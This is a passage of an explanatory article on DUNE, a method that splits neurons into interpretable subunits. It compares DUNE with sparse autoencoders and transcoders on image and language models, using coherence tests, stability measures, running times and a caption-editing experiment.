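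The choice between k-means and HDBSCAN matters less than the use of footprints. In a smaller version with four subunits per neuron, several changes to the clustering lowered coherence and raised predictability. For example, reducing the footprints' dimensionality with UMAP before clustering lowered coherence from 62.7 to 54.2 and raised predictability from 28.6 to 39.2. Tuning the settings for one measure may therefore make the other worse.

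DUNE had the highest coherence in every other image model and layer tested, but its results on the remaining measures varied. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, DUNE's predictability was 18.5, barely above the original channels' 18.2 and far below Matching Pursuit's 33.0.

### Stability and running time

To measure stability, Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same data, paired the most similar units from different runs and averaged the pairs' cosine similarity. DUNE scored 91.7%, the Archetypal SAE 86.9% and the other SAEs between 13% and 81%.

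This comparison favours DUNE because its runs differ only through small numerical differences in the clustering, while each SAE run starts from different random weights. DUNE's pairs must also come from the same original neuron, although the score includes a penalty when the number of subunits changes. Clustering two separate halves of the data, as in the earlier test, would be a harder check.

Building the DUNE layer took 26 to 30 hours on one GPU, or a little over two minutes per neuron. Once built, it processed a batch of 256 pictures in 436 milliseconds, compared with 374 for the original network, 408 to 418 for most SAEs and 1,083 for Matching Pursuit.

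### Removing an object from a caption

Editing the subunits gives more direct evidence about them than their coherence does. Bağcı and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures, on 2,955 picture-object pairs from the COCO dataset. They asked the model whether the object was present and used gradient times activation to find the units that pushed the answer towards "Yes" over "No". They then suppressed those units and asked for a new caption.

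Target removal is the share of captions that no longer mention the object, as classified by a language model. Retention is the share of other COCO objects in the original caption that the new caption still mentions. For each method, the table shows the setting with the highest product of target removal and retention. It also shows a second DUNE setting with target removal similar to that of the other methods.

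| Units suppressed | Target removed | Other objects retained | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 55.4% | 41.3% | 22.9 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 52.9% | 60.4% | 31.9 |
| DUNE, units with 80% of the "Yes" attribution | 54.1% | 67.0% | 36.3 |
| DUNE, units with 100% of the "Yes" attribution | 69.1% | 56.3% | 38.9 |

When the methods remove the target about equally often, DUNE keeps the most other objects. SAEs start at a disadvantage because they only approximate the activations. Without suppression, the Archetypal SAE's version lost 9% of the targets and 20% of the other objects, while DUNE's lost about 1% and 3%, the same as the original neurons.

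Even DUNE's best setting loses nearly half of the other objects. Retention also doesn't penalize invented objects. In one example, the new caption had a bird in place of the dog, and in another it had a tractor in place of the train.

These results show that the subunits separate concepts well enough to be useful for editing. Later layers still receive only the sum, though, so the rest of the model may not treat a neuron's groups differently.

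### Results in language models

Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to two small language models, again splitting the output dimensions of an MLP layer. The footprints cover the layer's hidden units, which are less arbitrary axes than those neuron embeddings depend on, but the output dimensions DUNE splits are themselves axes of the residual stream.

In layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, with about 25 subunits per dimension, the results were mixed.

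| Test | Original | DUNE | Best SAE or transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a written description predict whether the unit fires? | 62.1 | 75.9 | 80.7 |
| Can a judge spot the odd text among five? | 20.3 | 20.8 | 32.3 |
| Can a text encoder tell activating texts from others? | 66.9 | 69.5 | 84.7 |
| Does a description predict how strongly the unit fires? | 1.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Guessing would score about 20% in the odd-one-out test, so DUNE's subunits do no better than chance. This seems to be because the test counts weak activations as firing. When only activations above 75% of a unit's maximum counted, DUNE's score rose to 38.3, not far below the 42.6 of the best SAE that Bağcı and colleagues mention. In the first test in the table, a 25% cut-off was enough to put DUNE ahead of every other method, at 85.5. Strong activations are therefore a safer basis for describing a subunit than weak ones.

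One dimension had 24 subunits. The judges' descriptions of eight of them include Middle Eastern politics, biological terms and system logs, which are plausibly separate meanings. But one subunit responds to HTML tags and CSS classes and another to font styles in web design, which could be two parts of the same concept.

DUNE again reproduced the activations exactly in another Gemma layer and in Qwen3 0.6B, but its scores relative to the SAEs varied. In both cases, some SAEs scored higher than DUNE on predicting how strongly a unit fires.

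### Compared with sparse autoencoders

An SAE has to rebuild a layer's activations x from its features f. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the standard training objective, which is to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σⱼ |fⱼ|

Here x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes its errors, and the second pushes most features towards zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. Having fewer active features usually makes the reconstruction less accurate.

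DUNE avoids this trade-off but has other limits, which Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge.

**The method works only on linear layers and convolutions that cover one position.** These include the MLP layers of transformers but not attention heads. SAEs don't have this restriction because they need only a layer's activations.

**DUNE duplicates concepts.** It handles each neuron separately, so if 50 neurons respond to dogs, the rebuilt layer can have 50 dog subunits. An SAE can represent the same concept with a single feature. Bağcı and colleagues suggest using the correlation between subunits to remove duplicates, but then the sum is no longer exact.

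**Its activations are dense and partly negative.** Nearly every subunit is nonzero on every input, while most of the SAEs in the comparison aimed for about 20 active features per token. Negative values make the subunits harder to interpret. If one subunit is at 8 and another at −5, the neuron's value is only 3, although one of its concepts is strongly present.

SAEs don't always recover one feature per concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. DUNE behaves similarly when the minimum group size is smaller. The paper also lists feature absorption, which can occur when one concept contains another. For example, a feature for dogs may not activate on poodles because a poodle feature already accounts for them.

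Learned features can also vary between training runs. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that about 9,800 of 32,000 transcoder features in one layer of Gemma 3 4B had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those closely followed a single neuron of the original model. In late layers across 13 transcoders, such "neuron features" made up roughly half of all feature activity. This supports starting from the model's own neurons, as DUNE does. Arora and colleagues similarly recommend comparing every new dictionary method with plain neurons.

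But transcoders also found concepts that single neurons lacked. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The strongest example for the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase 76% of the time, while the strongest example for neurons almost never did. Splitting neurons is unlikely to close this gap, because rare phrases would often fall below the minimum group size.

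In the same study, language model neurons at their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, and they became clearly polysemantic only over a wider range of activations. If only strong activations matter, an activation threshold is a simpler step to try before splitting a neuron, and it may be enough.

The other step is to separate positive from negative activations. In models such as Llama and Gemma, each hidden unit's activation is a product that can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that positive and negative activations are driven by nearly perpendicular input directions, so they treat each neuron as two features.

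DUNE is the better choice for studying one neuron, because its subunits account for that neuron's whole activation. An SAE is suitable for studying how a layer represents a concept, if the analyst checks how much of the original activation the SAE loses.
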